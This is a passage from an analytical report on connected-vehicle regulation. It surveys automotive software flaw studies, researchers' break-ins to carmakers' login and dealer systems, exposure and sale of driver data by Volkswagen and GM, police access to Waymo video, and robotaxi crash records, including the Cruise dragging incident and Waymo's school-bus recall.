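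In 72 of the 180 flaws, the program failed to check the size or length of data before using it, which can cause memory errors that crash the software, leak data or let an intruder take control. Wi-Fi software had 42 of the flaws, more than any other module, followed by audio with 22. Flaws in Wi-Fi software are a particular concern because an attacker may be able to reach them without touching the car.

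Most of the common kinds of flaw took one to four months to fix, but some in the Wi-Fi software and in the links between processors took about a year. These times end when a correction appears in the public code. Owners wait longer, because the supplier still has to send the correction to the carmaker, which has to test it and install it in cars. The sample also leaves out software with secret code, which may include much driver-assistance software.

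The group's studies differ on where most flaws are. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025) counted 1,663 reported flaws from 2018 to September 2024. Basu and colleagues, citing that work, say about 67 per cent concerned systems-on-chip. In the 413-flaw study, apps, websites and cloud services had become the most common location. The studies cover different periods and select flaws differently, and companies' incentives to report flaws also vary. A chip supplier has to tell its customers about a flaw so that they can install the correction, whereas a carmaker that repairs its own server may never announce the flaw because customers have nothing to install.

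At Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest held outside China, researchers win prizes by demonstrating previously unknown flaws. In 2024, David Berard and Vincent Dehors of the security company Synacktiv combined two flaws to take over the component that connects a Tesla to the mobile network, according to VicOne's *Breaking Into Tesla's IVI System*.

A chain like this is hard to represent in a count of flaws. *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model S Iris Modem ql_atfwd Command Injection Code Execution Vulnerability* (Zero Day Initiative, 2025) describes one Tesla modem flaw from the contest. To use it, an attacker must already be able to run code on the system. The flaw looks minor on its own, but combined with one that provides that access, it gives full control of the modem. The organisers told Tesla about it in February 2024 and published it 14 months later, so a count by publication date places it in 2025 rather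 than 2024.

### Why more flaws need not mean more danger

The number of known flaws depends on how many exist and how hard people look for them. Suppose one carmaker's cars have 20 flaws, and the company pays testers who find half of them. Another's have 60, but the company discourages testing and outsiders find 5 per cent. The first carmaker has ten known flaws and the second has three, although the second's cars have three times as many flaws. Basu's group found that chip manufacturers differ in how openly they report flaws, so this distortion affects real data.

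The same problem affects trends. *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities more than double in Q2* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company PCA Cyber Security counted 161 high-severity flaws in the second quarter of 2026, up from 75 in the first. Cars are unlikely to have become twice as vulnerable in three months. Much of the rise more plausibly comes from changes in how many people were looking, what tools they had and when suppliers published their findings.

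Severity ratings are not comparable either. High-severity flaws made up about 47 per cent of PCA's 345 flaws and 45 per cent of the Gothenburg sample, but high and critical flaws together made up only about 11 per cent of those in the Chinese contests. PCA rates any flaw that gives access to sensitive personal data as high severity. By that standard, many of the contest flaws that Wang and colleagues rated low or medium would count as high.

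A count of flaws also gives a flaw in one model the same weight as a flaw in millions of cars. *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* (DeGeurin, July 2026) reported a weakness in models from brands including Honda, Toyota and Jeep. That weakness could add a single entry to a database, the same as a flaw in a rarely sold luxury car.

To estimate risk, a regulator would need to know how many cars have a flaw, how often attackers try to use it, how often they succeed, and what harm follows. None of these studies measures how often attackers try. They are much better evidence about the causes of flaws, because the same mistakes recur in samples that researchers collected in different ways.

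### Two carmakers' login servers

In *Hacking Two Automakers*, the security researchers Shah and Curry (2026) describe how they exploited several ordinary mistakes together to take over the servers that handled customer logins for two carmakers. The companies asked not to be named.

The pair carried out two investigations and published both reports on 7 November 2026. They investigated the American systems in early 2026 and tested a car in February, according to The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026). They investigated Australian systems in July, as Shah (2026) explains in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*.

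In the United States, both carmakers used ForgeRock, a commercial product that stores customer accounts and checks logins. It comes with an administration console, which ForgeRock advises operators in its security guide to remove or protect. The console was still present on these servers and accepted the default password from the product's documentation.

A filter in front of the servers blocked direct requests to the console, but the researchers got past it because the filter and the server behind it interpreted some requests differently. The filter was the only real obstacle, since the password was public knowledge. They could then use the console to run their own code on the server, change a customer's login details and sign in as that customer.

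The researchers could do anything the car's owner can do through the phone app. They could see the car's location and condition, lock and unlock the doors, and start and stop the engine. Depending on the model and subscription, the apps could also sound the horn or flash the lights, but they offered no control over steering or braking. In the test, the researchers unlocked a car and started its engine with the owner standing beside it.

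An owner might not have noticed a real attack. According to The Hacker News, changing the login details did not log the owner out of the app, and the researchers could divert alerts to their own phone.

Shah and Curry report that they could have opened a session for any customer account on the affected servers. They inferred this from the access they had gained. They sent commands only to cars they owned or had permission to use. The servers served customers in several regions, but the researchers tested the complete attack only on American accounts and cars. Both carmakers fixed the problem within about two hours of the report and replaced the affected credentials.

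The Australian systems had different weaknesses. An administration tool for employees was open to the public internet, and many of its functions required only keys found in the code that its login page sent to every visitor. The researchers could use a car's number plate to identify the owner's account and email address.

This tool could add features to a car or attach a second user to the owner's account, but Shah found that it could not control a car remotely. The researchers needed the identity system for that. They found administrator credentials for it in other public code, apparently intended for a test version of the system. A filter blocked them here too.

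*Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the researchers got past the filter and exploited a badly configured second login check, which let them take over accounts and unlock cars. They could also obtain customers' names, phone numbers and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords). Together, the two investigations covered cars in Australia, the United States and Canada.

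The two-hour repair covered only the flaws found in the first investigation. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* describes the credentials and login-check flaws as patched, but Shah gives no date for the Australian repair. According to The Hacker News, the Australian systems belong to the same brands. If so, the brands' Australian systems still had similar serious weaknesses about five months after the American repair.

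### Kia, Subaru and a dealer platform

Other researchers have found comparable mistakes in systems for dealers and employees. The Kia attack that needed only a licence plate number relied on flaws in the company's dealer portal, which a team that included Curry found in June 2024. The attack took about 30 seconds, according to Paganini (2024) in *Hacking Kia cars made after 2013 using just their license plate*. It worked on any car with the necessary hardware, even if the owner had no subscription to the connected service.

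In November 2024 Shah and Curry found a way into Subaru's administration panel for employees. The panel let them reset an employee's password without confirmation, and they bypassed the second login check, according to Security Affairs' *Subaru Starlink flaw allowed experts to remotely hack cars*. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* says this gave them access to all of Subaru's connected vehicles and customer accounts in the United States, Canada and Japan.

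A security flaw made it possible to start, stop, lock, unlock and locate a Subaru, and to retrieve a year of its location history, accurate to within 5 metres. Access to the location history made the flaw a serious privacy threat even to someone whose car was never unlocked or stolen. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

CyberInsider's *Web portal flaws allowed hackers to remotely unlock cars across the U.S* reports a similar case at a US carmaker's dealer platform. Users needed an invitation and a second login check, but the registration system did not verify that an invitation was genuine. The login check therefore offered little protection, because an outsider could register as a legitimate user. Eaton Zveare, the researcher who found the flaw, could have accessed the systems of more than 1,000 dealers and unlocked cars remotely.

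In all these cases, the final command came from the manufacturer's genuine service and appeared to be authorized by the owner or an employee, so checks inside the car that reject forged messages would not have stopped it. In the Jeep demonstration, by contrast, better separation between the infotainment unit and the brakes would have blocked the most dangerous part of the attack.

These flaws also differ in their consequences. They could help a thief or a stalker and could affect a very large number of owners, but the researchers did not gain control of a moving car's brakes. An intruder in a back end can misuse the commands it offers, so a carmaker can limit the harm by offering fewer commands or by making the car refuse dangerous ones while moving. For the argument about equal weight, these cases are stronger evidence on theft and privacy than on crashes.

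### What an independent test before sale would have caught

Most of the failures above would have shown up in well-known checks, provided that someone included the right systems:

| Failure | Check that could have found it |
|---|---|
| Administration console with a default password | Comparison of the servers with the supplier's security guide |
| Filter and server that interpret requests differently | Attempts by skilled testers to get past the filter |
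| Credentials in public code | Automated search of the code before each release |
| Employee password reset without confirmation | Test of the employee login system |
| Registration without a valid invitation | Test of the dealer registration system |
| Missing length checks in chip software | Automated tests of the software with malformed data |
| Components with fixes available since 2017 | Comparison of the car's components with public lists of flaws |

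The console with the default password is the clearest example, because an assessor with access to the live servers and the supplier's guide could have found it without inventing a new attack. The mismatch between the filter and the server would have been harder to find, but removing the console or changing its password would have blocked this route even if the mismatch remained.

A test of the vehicle alone would probably have missed all the back-end cases. The dealer portal and the employee panel are not parts of the car, and a tester with the owner's app would not normally use them. An independent test therefore has to cover every system that can send the car a command or retrieve its data, including those run by suppliers and dealers. This extends the test substantially, since Wang and colleagues report that a connected car communicates with 5.1 cloud platforms on average.

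Timing is a further difficulty because back ends can change after a car is sold. Kia's flaw affected cars made over roughly a decade, and a portal that the company built or changed after a car went on sale could not have been part of that car's original test. A developer can also leave credentials in a web page's code years after approval. A test before sale can establish a good starting point for back ends, but the operator has to repeat the checks after each significant change.

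Flaws in chip software may be present long before a car is sold, but a team testing the finished car without the program code would have trouble finding most of them. The chip supplier is much better placed to find them. Basu and colleagues recommend that buyers choosing a supplier test how the software handles malformed data and insist on programming methods that prevent memory errors. An independent assessor could then review the test evidence instead of repeating all the work on each car.

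The Chinese contests are the best evidence that testing finished vehicles before sale is worthwhile. Participants started without technical documents and found an average of about 12 confirmed flaws per model in roughly two weeks. Their method did not require the cars to be on sale, so manufacturers could have held the same contests before launch and corrected many of these flaws before any customer was exposed.

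Rewards for the contests came to more than $340,000 and vehicle rental to about $51,000, together roughly $8,000 per model. Organising the contests and analysing the results took 98 person-months, about two per model. Even a more thorough test costing ten times as much would be hard to call unaffordable for a model that sells in the hundreds of thousands.

Testing in advance is still useful even if a carmaker can repair a server within hours, because a quick repair limits the damage only after a researcher has reported the flaw. In the American case, the repair took two hours from the report, but the console could have been open for months or years before that. Neither of the November reports mentions malicious use and, as Mascellino notes, neither says whether the researchers checked for it. Flaws in the car itself take longer to repair than those on a server, and those in a chip's permanent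 start-up code may be impossible to repair.

The harder objection is that testing can miss flaws. A model with 12 known flaws may have three others or 300. Two teams can estimate how many remain by testing the same car independently and comparing their results. If each team finds 12 flaws and four are the same, the second team has found a third of the first team's flaws. If it has also found about a third of all the flaws, the car has about 36. The teams have found 20 different flaws, so about 16 remain undiscovered.

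This estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so their results overlap more and the estimate is too low. It is still useful as a warning. If two competent teams find almost entirely different flaws, the car probably has many more, and fixing only the ones they found would be a poor basis for approving it.

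## Exposure and misuse of vehicle data

The flaw in Subaru's employee panel exposed a year of each car's location history, and most of the flaws confirmed in the Chinese contests could have led to a data breach. Even without an intruder, a company can leave its records open by mistake, sell them or hand them to the police.

### What the cars record and why

An ordinary connected car can record where it goes and how its owner drives. OnStar, the communications and navigation system that General Motors (GM) put in most of its new cars after 2015, tracked speed, sharp turns, hard braking and seat belt use, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It sometimes recorded location every three seconds. TechRadar's *Over 800,000 electric car owners and drivers may have had private info* describes a Volkswagen electric car that logged its position whenever the driver switched it off, which showed where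 the driver had stopped.

A robotaxi records much more. Under its privacy policy, updated in August, Waymo (2026) collects each trip's route, pickup point and destination, and films the inside of the car throughout the trip. It records sound in the cabin only during support calls or when a rider turns on the microphones. Exterior cameras film the street and can capture faces and licence plates. The cars have as many as 29 cameras, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026).

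Waymo uses recordings to map roads and to test and improve its cars. Developers train perception software to recognise pedestrians using large numbers of recorded examples. Recordings of the software's mistakes and of rare events are also useful for regression testing every later version, so developers have good reason to keep some street video for years, but they do not need to know who the people in it are.

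The case for keeping cabin video is weaker. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* lists uses such as checking that the car is clean, finding lost property, helping in an emergency and enforcing the rules. Most of these uses end soon after the trip, but the privacy policy also allows the company to use camera recordings for research and new products. The policy sets no fixed period for keeping video. Waymo keeps names and trip histories while an account is active, and other information for as long as its stated purposes reasonably require, which could be a very long time if one purpose is improving the product. Cruise, a former competitor, was only slightly more specific, promising in *Cameras inside the car for safety and support* that it would ordinarily keep cabin video for "short periods of time".

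### The Volkswagen exposure

In December 2024 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, had left data on about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Škodas open on the internet. The data included several terabytes in Amazon cloud storage, according to Centro's *Unprotected VW Data Exposed Locations Of 800,000 EVs* (2025).

Two misconfigured Cariad applications caused the exposure. A whistleblower told the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), the German hackers' association, which alerted Cariad on 26 November. Cariad closed the gap the same day, but the data had already been accessible for months, and the records often went back much further, according to Notebookcheck. Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* reports that the exposure affected only cars whose drivers had signed up for online services.

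The Volkswagen breach exposed precise locations for about 460,000 of the 800,000 cars affected. Some were accurate to 10 centimetres, according to CyberInsider's *VW Suffers Major Breach Exposing Location of 800,000 Electric Vehicles*. Many headlines implied that the exact locations of all 800,000 were exposed, and *Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025), a study of connected-car risks, repeats this.

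Volkswagen and its critics disagreed about how easy it was to identify the drivers. Cariad replied that it stored the data under pseudonyms and that they included no passwords or payment details. In a statement quoted by Evertiq, Volkswagen stressed that the CCC had needed considerable expertise and time to get past several safeguards and combine data sets, and had extracted individual customer data for only some users. Kosma Złotowski, a member of the European Parliament, wrote in a question to the European Commission, *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles* (2025), that the data were easily accessible and that outsiders could match them to the owners' personal details.

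The safeguards did not keep the CCC out. Pseudonyms also offer limited protection for location histories, because the places a person visits can reveal who they are. *Der Spiegel* traced the car of Nadja Weippert, the mayor of Tostedt in Lower Saxony, between her town hall and her physiotherapist. It also found data on 35 Hamburg police cars, on employees of the German intelligence services, and on people who drove to the US air base at Ramstein.

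Recording locations less precisely would have given drivers only limited protection. Suppose a region has 100,000 cars and 1,000 districts, and the data include only the districts where each car spends the night and the working day. There are a million possible pairs of districts. If homes and workplaces were spread evenly and independently, each car would share its pair with an average of only 0.1 other cars, so anyone who knew roughly where a driver lived and worked could probably identify the car. Real commuters cluster, so more cars would share a pair. Deleting old records protects drivers more, because a leak cannot expose journeys that the company no longer has on file.

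The case is good evidence that outsiders could have tracked a very large number of people, but it does not show that any did, since the published findings describe what the CCC and *Der Spiegel* could access.

### General Motors and the data brokers

GM sold its customers' data itself. The sale involved no break-in or unsecured system, so encryption and access checks would not have prevented it.

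GM presented OnStar's Smart Driver feature as a way for drivers to assess their own habits. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that the enrolment process was misleading. According to The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info*, the consent screen also offered an unrelated feature that sent safety and diagnostic notifications. Anyone who accepted the notifications had to join Smart Driver too, and some people joined without realising it.

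GM sold the data to the brokers LexisNexis and Verisk, which supplied it to insurers. Some insurers used the data to help set premiums. The New York Times reported the practice in 2024, and GM ended Smart Driver less than two months later, before any regulator had ordered it to, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026).

The FTC's order bans GM from sharing location and driving data with consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile reports on people for insurers and lenders. The ban applies only to sharing with these agencies and lasts five years, after which GM may resume if customers expressly agree. The order's other requirements last 20 years. According to the FTC, GM must obtain express consent before it collects, uses or shares the data, with exceptions such as giving a car's location to emergency services.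 It must also let customers obtain a copy of their data and request its deletion.

The FTC (2026) confirmed in letters of 13 January 2026 to commenters on the draft that it was adopting the order unchanged. Two trade associations, for insurers and for data companies, had asked it to drop the five-year ban, arguing that the ban would hurt consumers, limit competition in insurance based on driving behaviour, and burden smaller insurers. The FTC answered that drivers who want a discount can still send their data directly to an insurer through a phone app or a device in the car. That seems right, and it leaves the choice with the driver.

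GM also reached settlements with two groups of state authorities. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) announced the first. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors* announced the second, which covers nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*.

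| Authority | Date | Payment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | January 2026 | None | Five-year ban on sharing with consumer reporting agencies; express consent for 20 years |
| California | May 2026, subject to court approval | $12.75 million | Five-year ban on such sales; deletion of stored driving data within 180 days, with limited exceptions |
| 36 attorneys general | October 2026 | $220 million | Express consent; internal and external privacy assessments; oversight and training of dealers |

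California's investigators estimated that GM earned about $20 million nationwide from the two brokers. The two payments total more than 11 times that. A company that anticipated the same income and payments, and ignored legal costs and damage to its reputation, would expect to profit only if it thought its chance of being caught was below about 9 per cent. But the sales continued from 2020 to 2024. California's privacy agency began investigating connected cars in 2023, before the newspaper report but three years after the sales started.

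### Who sees the robotaxi's video

A robotaxi company can share video because the police ask for it or because the company decides to. In April 2025 Los Angeles police obtained a Waymo recording of a hit-and-run in which a human driver in another car struck a pedestrian. They then posted the clip on YouTube to ask for help finding the driver, as 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reports. The Waymo was not involved in the crash, but its recording may well have been valuable evidence.

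Some police requests are much wider. Phoenix New Times quotes a warrant in which police in Chandler, Arizona, asked for "any and all surveillance video captured by any Waymo Chrysler Pacifica van" in the area of an incident. Officers can use such a warrant without knowing whether a particular van recorded anything relevant, and the recordings will show passers-by who are not suspected of anything.

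Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or similar legal order. In a statement to ABC15's *Law enforcement using Waymo video footage to solve cases*, the company added that it challenges or rejects requests that are too broad. Police records from the Phoenix area offer some evidence that it does withhold footage. They show officers repeatedly asking for video of hit-and-runs involving Waymo's own cars and not receiving it, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026). Most of those cases remain unsolved, so a strict policy also has a downside for crash victims.

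Outsiders cannot tell how often Waymo shares video. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her* mentions at least nine search warrants, but Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* says the company doesn't disclose the number. Google's transparency report counts nearly 290,000 government requests for the first half of 2025, but that total combines all of Google's platforms, so it doesn't show how many involved Waymo.

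A warrant requirement also doesn't apply when the company contacts police on its own initiative. In July 2026 Waymo alerted police in San Mateo, California, to two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from one of its cars. According to the police, Waymo's systems had detected the behaviour, and the company disabled the car. Officers, who had heard that a firearm was involved, made a high-risk stop and later released the teenagers to their parents. Possible charges depended on the cabin video. Waymo's privacy policy allows it to share personal information in this way to protect the safety, rights and property of the company, its customers or others.

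Waymo's decision to call the police is easy to defend, since a human taxi driver might have done the same. The security expert Bruce Schneier compares the cameras to a driver who watches passengers in the mirror, but a mirror doesn't store a record of every ordinary trip. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT told NPR that the problem arises if companies use duties like these as a pretext for collecting identifiable data indiscriminately. Acquisti also doubts that passengers fully understand how companies will use the recordings.

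People on the street have even less say than riders, who can at least read the policy and take another taxi. In Europe, Waymo justifies its street recordings mainly by its "legitimate interest" in mapping and testing, a legal basis that doesn't require consent. People there who think a Waymo car has filmed them can ask to see the images or have them deleted, but this depends on their noticing the car. Waymo's *Cameras inside the car* says that its systems are not designed to use this data to identify individuals. That describes the company's own purpose, but the Los Angeles police used the same kind of recording to try to identify someone.

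### What drivers know and fear

Hegyi, of Óbuda University in Budapest, and Erdődi, of the University of Oslo, surveyed people about their own cars and received around 300 responses, about 90 per cent of them from Europe. Nearly 60 per cent of respondents thought that their car sent data to the manufacturer and to other companies, and the share was higher among owners of cars less than five years old. More than 90 per cent of those in Western Europe, and more than 60 per cent in Eastern Europe, considered it important that drivers be told. The vast majority had never received any information about what their car sent.

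If the respondents were a random sample, the 60 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. But Hegyi and Erdődi don't explain how they found the respondents, and people who worry about privacy may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The question about being told is also leading, since few people would say that being told is unimportant. No one checked what the respondents' cars sent, so the survey measures suspicion more than knowledge. Hegyi and Erdődi also give no figure for their conclusion that drivers often feel resigned to the risk because they lack alternatives.

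These problems probably can't explain the whole gap between the number of respondents who wanted information and the number who remembered receiving any. The gap doesn't prove that manufacturers gave no notice, though. GM's customers went through a consent screen, and many respondents may also have accepted a privacy notice without reading it, in which case the notice still failed to inform them.

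A larger American poll, which the Pew Research Center published in July 2026, found that 71 per cent of people would feel uncomfortable in a driverless car and that only 5 per cent had ridden in one. The poll is weak evidence about privacy, because their discomfort may be mainly about crashes.

### Should vehicle approval cover privacy?

An approval authority that considers only safety would have no reason to object to Volkswagen's or GM's data collection, since neither caused a crash. Someone who thinks approval exists to prevent injuries would consider this correct and leave the data collection to privacy regulators.

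There is a good case for leaving the misuse of vehicle data to privacy law rather than vehicle approval. Privacy law already carries heavy penalties, including fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It also applies wherever the data are held, whereas a vehicle authority examines a car. Volkswagen's mistake was in the settings of two server applications, which somebody could have changed at any time after the cars were approved. GM sold driving and location data, but it would probably have passed a check of its documents, because its privacy policy stated that it did not sell such data and an internal programme required it to tell customers who might receive their information.

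A law can also prevent harm without changing the car. GM sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians, but investigators found that the sales had not raised their insurance premiums, probably because the state bans insurers from using driving data to set rates.

This view is weak because privacy law mostly takes effect after data has been exposed or sold. The GDPR was in force throughout the Volkswagen exposure, and GM had been selling data for about four years before it stopped. Unlike a faulty brake part, a location history can't be reliably recalled once others have copied it. Even under the FTC's order, GM only has to ask the companies it supplied to delete the data they received.

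Some design decisions are also hard to reverse. GM must let customers switch off the collection of precise location, but only if "their vehicle has the necessary technology". Owners of other cars can still opt out, but they have to trust GM to honour the choice. Similarly, a car whose computer is too weak to process video on board has to send it to a server. However, an over-the-air update can add a missing setting, and a company can shorten its retention period without changing the car. An update can also make an approved car collect more data than before.

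Hegyi and Erdődi compared 16 standards and regulations and found that the main ones on vehicle cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434 and the UN regulation, do not focus on protecting users' personal data. The GDPR does, and it requires companies to consider data protection when they design a product, but currently no authority has to inspect a car for compliance before it goes on sale.

An assessor could check several things on a finished vehicle:

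- whether the data it sends match the manufacturer's published list
- whether the owner can switch off precise location and still receive safety functions and security updates
- whether a reset removes the previous user's contacts and journeys
- whether cabin cameras and microphones are off when the manufacturer claims they are.

These checks are modest, and the FTC's order suggests they are realistic. The order lets GM's customers refuse data collection, with narrow exceptions for communication they start themselves, safety and software updates. Manufacturers would know the requirements while designing the car, so meeting them need not delay a vehicle that could save lives.

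Giving data protection equal weight is therefore defensible, but in a narrower form than for cybersecurity. A car that secretly sends its owner's location, or offers no way to stop sending it, could reasonably fail approval even if it brakes well. A privacy regulator with continuing powers should oversee what the company later does with lawfully collected data, because no test of the car can predict it. Passengers and pedestrians need that regulator most, since they never agreed to a contract and cannot choose the car's settings.

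Safety and privacy can still conflict. Investigators need recordings to find out why a crash happened, and rules for automated driving require some data recording for that reason. One commenter on the GM order asked the FTC to narrow its exception for safety, security and crime prevention, and to make GM log every use of it. The FTC did not change the exception, citing the importance of safe vehicle operation. Logging was the better of the two proposals, because it would let an auditor check whether GM was using the exception for safety, and engineers would still have the data they need.

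## The record of robotaxi fleets on public roads

Robotaxis have now driven enough miles without anyone at the wheel for researchers to compare their rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers, and the rate for Waymo's cars is much lower. But robotaxis have blocked streets, driven past stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes. Failures like these often injure nobody, so crash rates can leave them out.

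### Waymo's crashes and those of human drivers

The newest comparison comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's researchers compared its crashes, taken from the reports that operators must send to NHTSA, with police records of crashes by human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas.

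The figures for human drivers are weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. The human rate for injury crashes is also adjusted upward, because an estimated 32 per cent of those crashes are never reported to the police.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
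| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the rate for human drivers. Seven of these injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and nine injured cyclists, compared with 65. The improvement was greatest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. It was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, but needless braking can also cause rear-end crashes, and the totals do not distinguish between these cases.

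Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower. The choice of city affects the comparison more. Waymo's injury rate is 90 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71 per cent lower in Phoenix, mostly because the human rates differ, at 6.71 and 1.95. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56.

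In September Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. The figure is an estimate equal to the expected number of injury crashes minus the actual number, assuming one injured person per crash.

Waymo's employees did the analysis, but they have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and the data are available for others to check. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re instead used insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. It found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving the newest cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a partial check that does not depend on mileage. It compares the mix of crash types for all the companies that reported driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but they cannot show how often the cars crash.

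### What the comparison leaves out

In the podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), Koopman again objects to combining miles from many versions of the software. He adds that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash, and that cars that stop unexpectedly can endanger other road users.

Trips without passengers probably explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries. The objection about stopped cars is harder to answer. Waymo counts only crashes that involve contact with its own car, so its figures exclude a crash in which a driver swerves around a stranded robotaxi and hits a cyclist. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, but dozens of human-driven cars seldom break down near each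 other at the same time.

The data also include few of the most severe crashes, and Waymo does not yet report deaths separately. Its percentages imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. If that rate is exact, the true reduction could still be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent because of chance. Even the low end is a large improvement, but three crashes are too few to show much about how future ones might happen.

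Finally, the comparison covers only surface streets, so it says nothing about freeways, where Waymo has had some of its most serious recent problems.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car steered right and braked hard but still ran her over. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

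After a collision, Cruise's software made the car either stay still or move out of traffic, depending partly on where the impact had occurred. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified this collision as a side impact, made the car pull over, and failed to detect that someone was under it. Pulling over was meant as a safety measure, but it caused further harm. No part had broken and no connection had dropped, so the problem was a gap in the design, which falls under the safety of the intended functionality.

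Cruise estimated that the same flaw would lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A 10-million-mile test would have had about a 63 per cent chance of revealing the flaw if such collisions happened once every 10 million miles, but only about a 10 per cent chance if they happened once every 100 million. Simulating a person on the ground beneath a stopped car would have been a much cheaper way to find it. Cruise simulated comparable situations only after the crash.

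The recall covered 950 copies of the driving software. Cruise, which had already halted its driverless fleet, wrote an update that would have kept the car still in the same circumstances and installed it on its supervised test cars. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) records that the regulator closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had gone out of business.

Cruise's statements to regulators about the crash led to a separate case. In a video call with NHTSA the morning after the crash, employees described the collision but not the dragging. They tried to play a video, but technical problems kept them from showing the dragging. That afternoon Cruise gave NHTSA the full video, but its written report left out the dragging, and it did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed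 to a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if the company met certain conditions.

This also affects the crash statistics, because operators write the reports they are based on. A researcher counting crashes would have found this one in the federal data but would not have learned from Cruise's account what happened after the impact. Waymo's comparison reduces this problem by using police reports to classify serious injuries.

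### An update that made cars pass school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The fault came from a software update. Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and should move. Regression testing is meant to catch this kind of fault, where a change to one part of a system makes an existing feature behave dangerously.

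Waymo released the update widely in mid-September, and its monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. Waymo corrected all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing about eight weeks after the first known case. There were no collisions, but police issued 12 citations. Over-the-air updates spread both the fault and the repair. Because Waymo owns the cars, the repair did not depend on owners visiting a dealer, unlike the repair for the hacked Jeep.

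The problem continued after the repair. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes this sequence and notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The immediate cause was the assistant's mistake, which an update to the prediction software could not have corrected. Waymo could, however, make its cars stay stopped whenever their own sensors detect flashing lights.

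Another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The NTSB added the incident to its inquiry.

### Stranded cars in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 that day. But they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many cars asked at once that requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

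Suppose the assistants can answer 100 requests a minute and usually receive 60. If a power cut raises this to 150, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After ten minutes, 500 requests are waiting, and a new one takes five minutes to reach an assistant. A service with plenty of spare capacity on a normal day can therefore fail quickly when many cars need help at once for the same reason.

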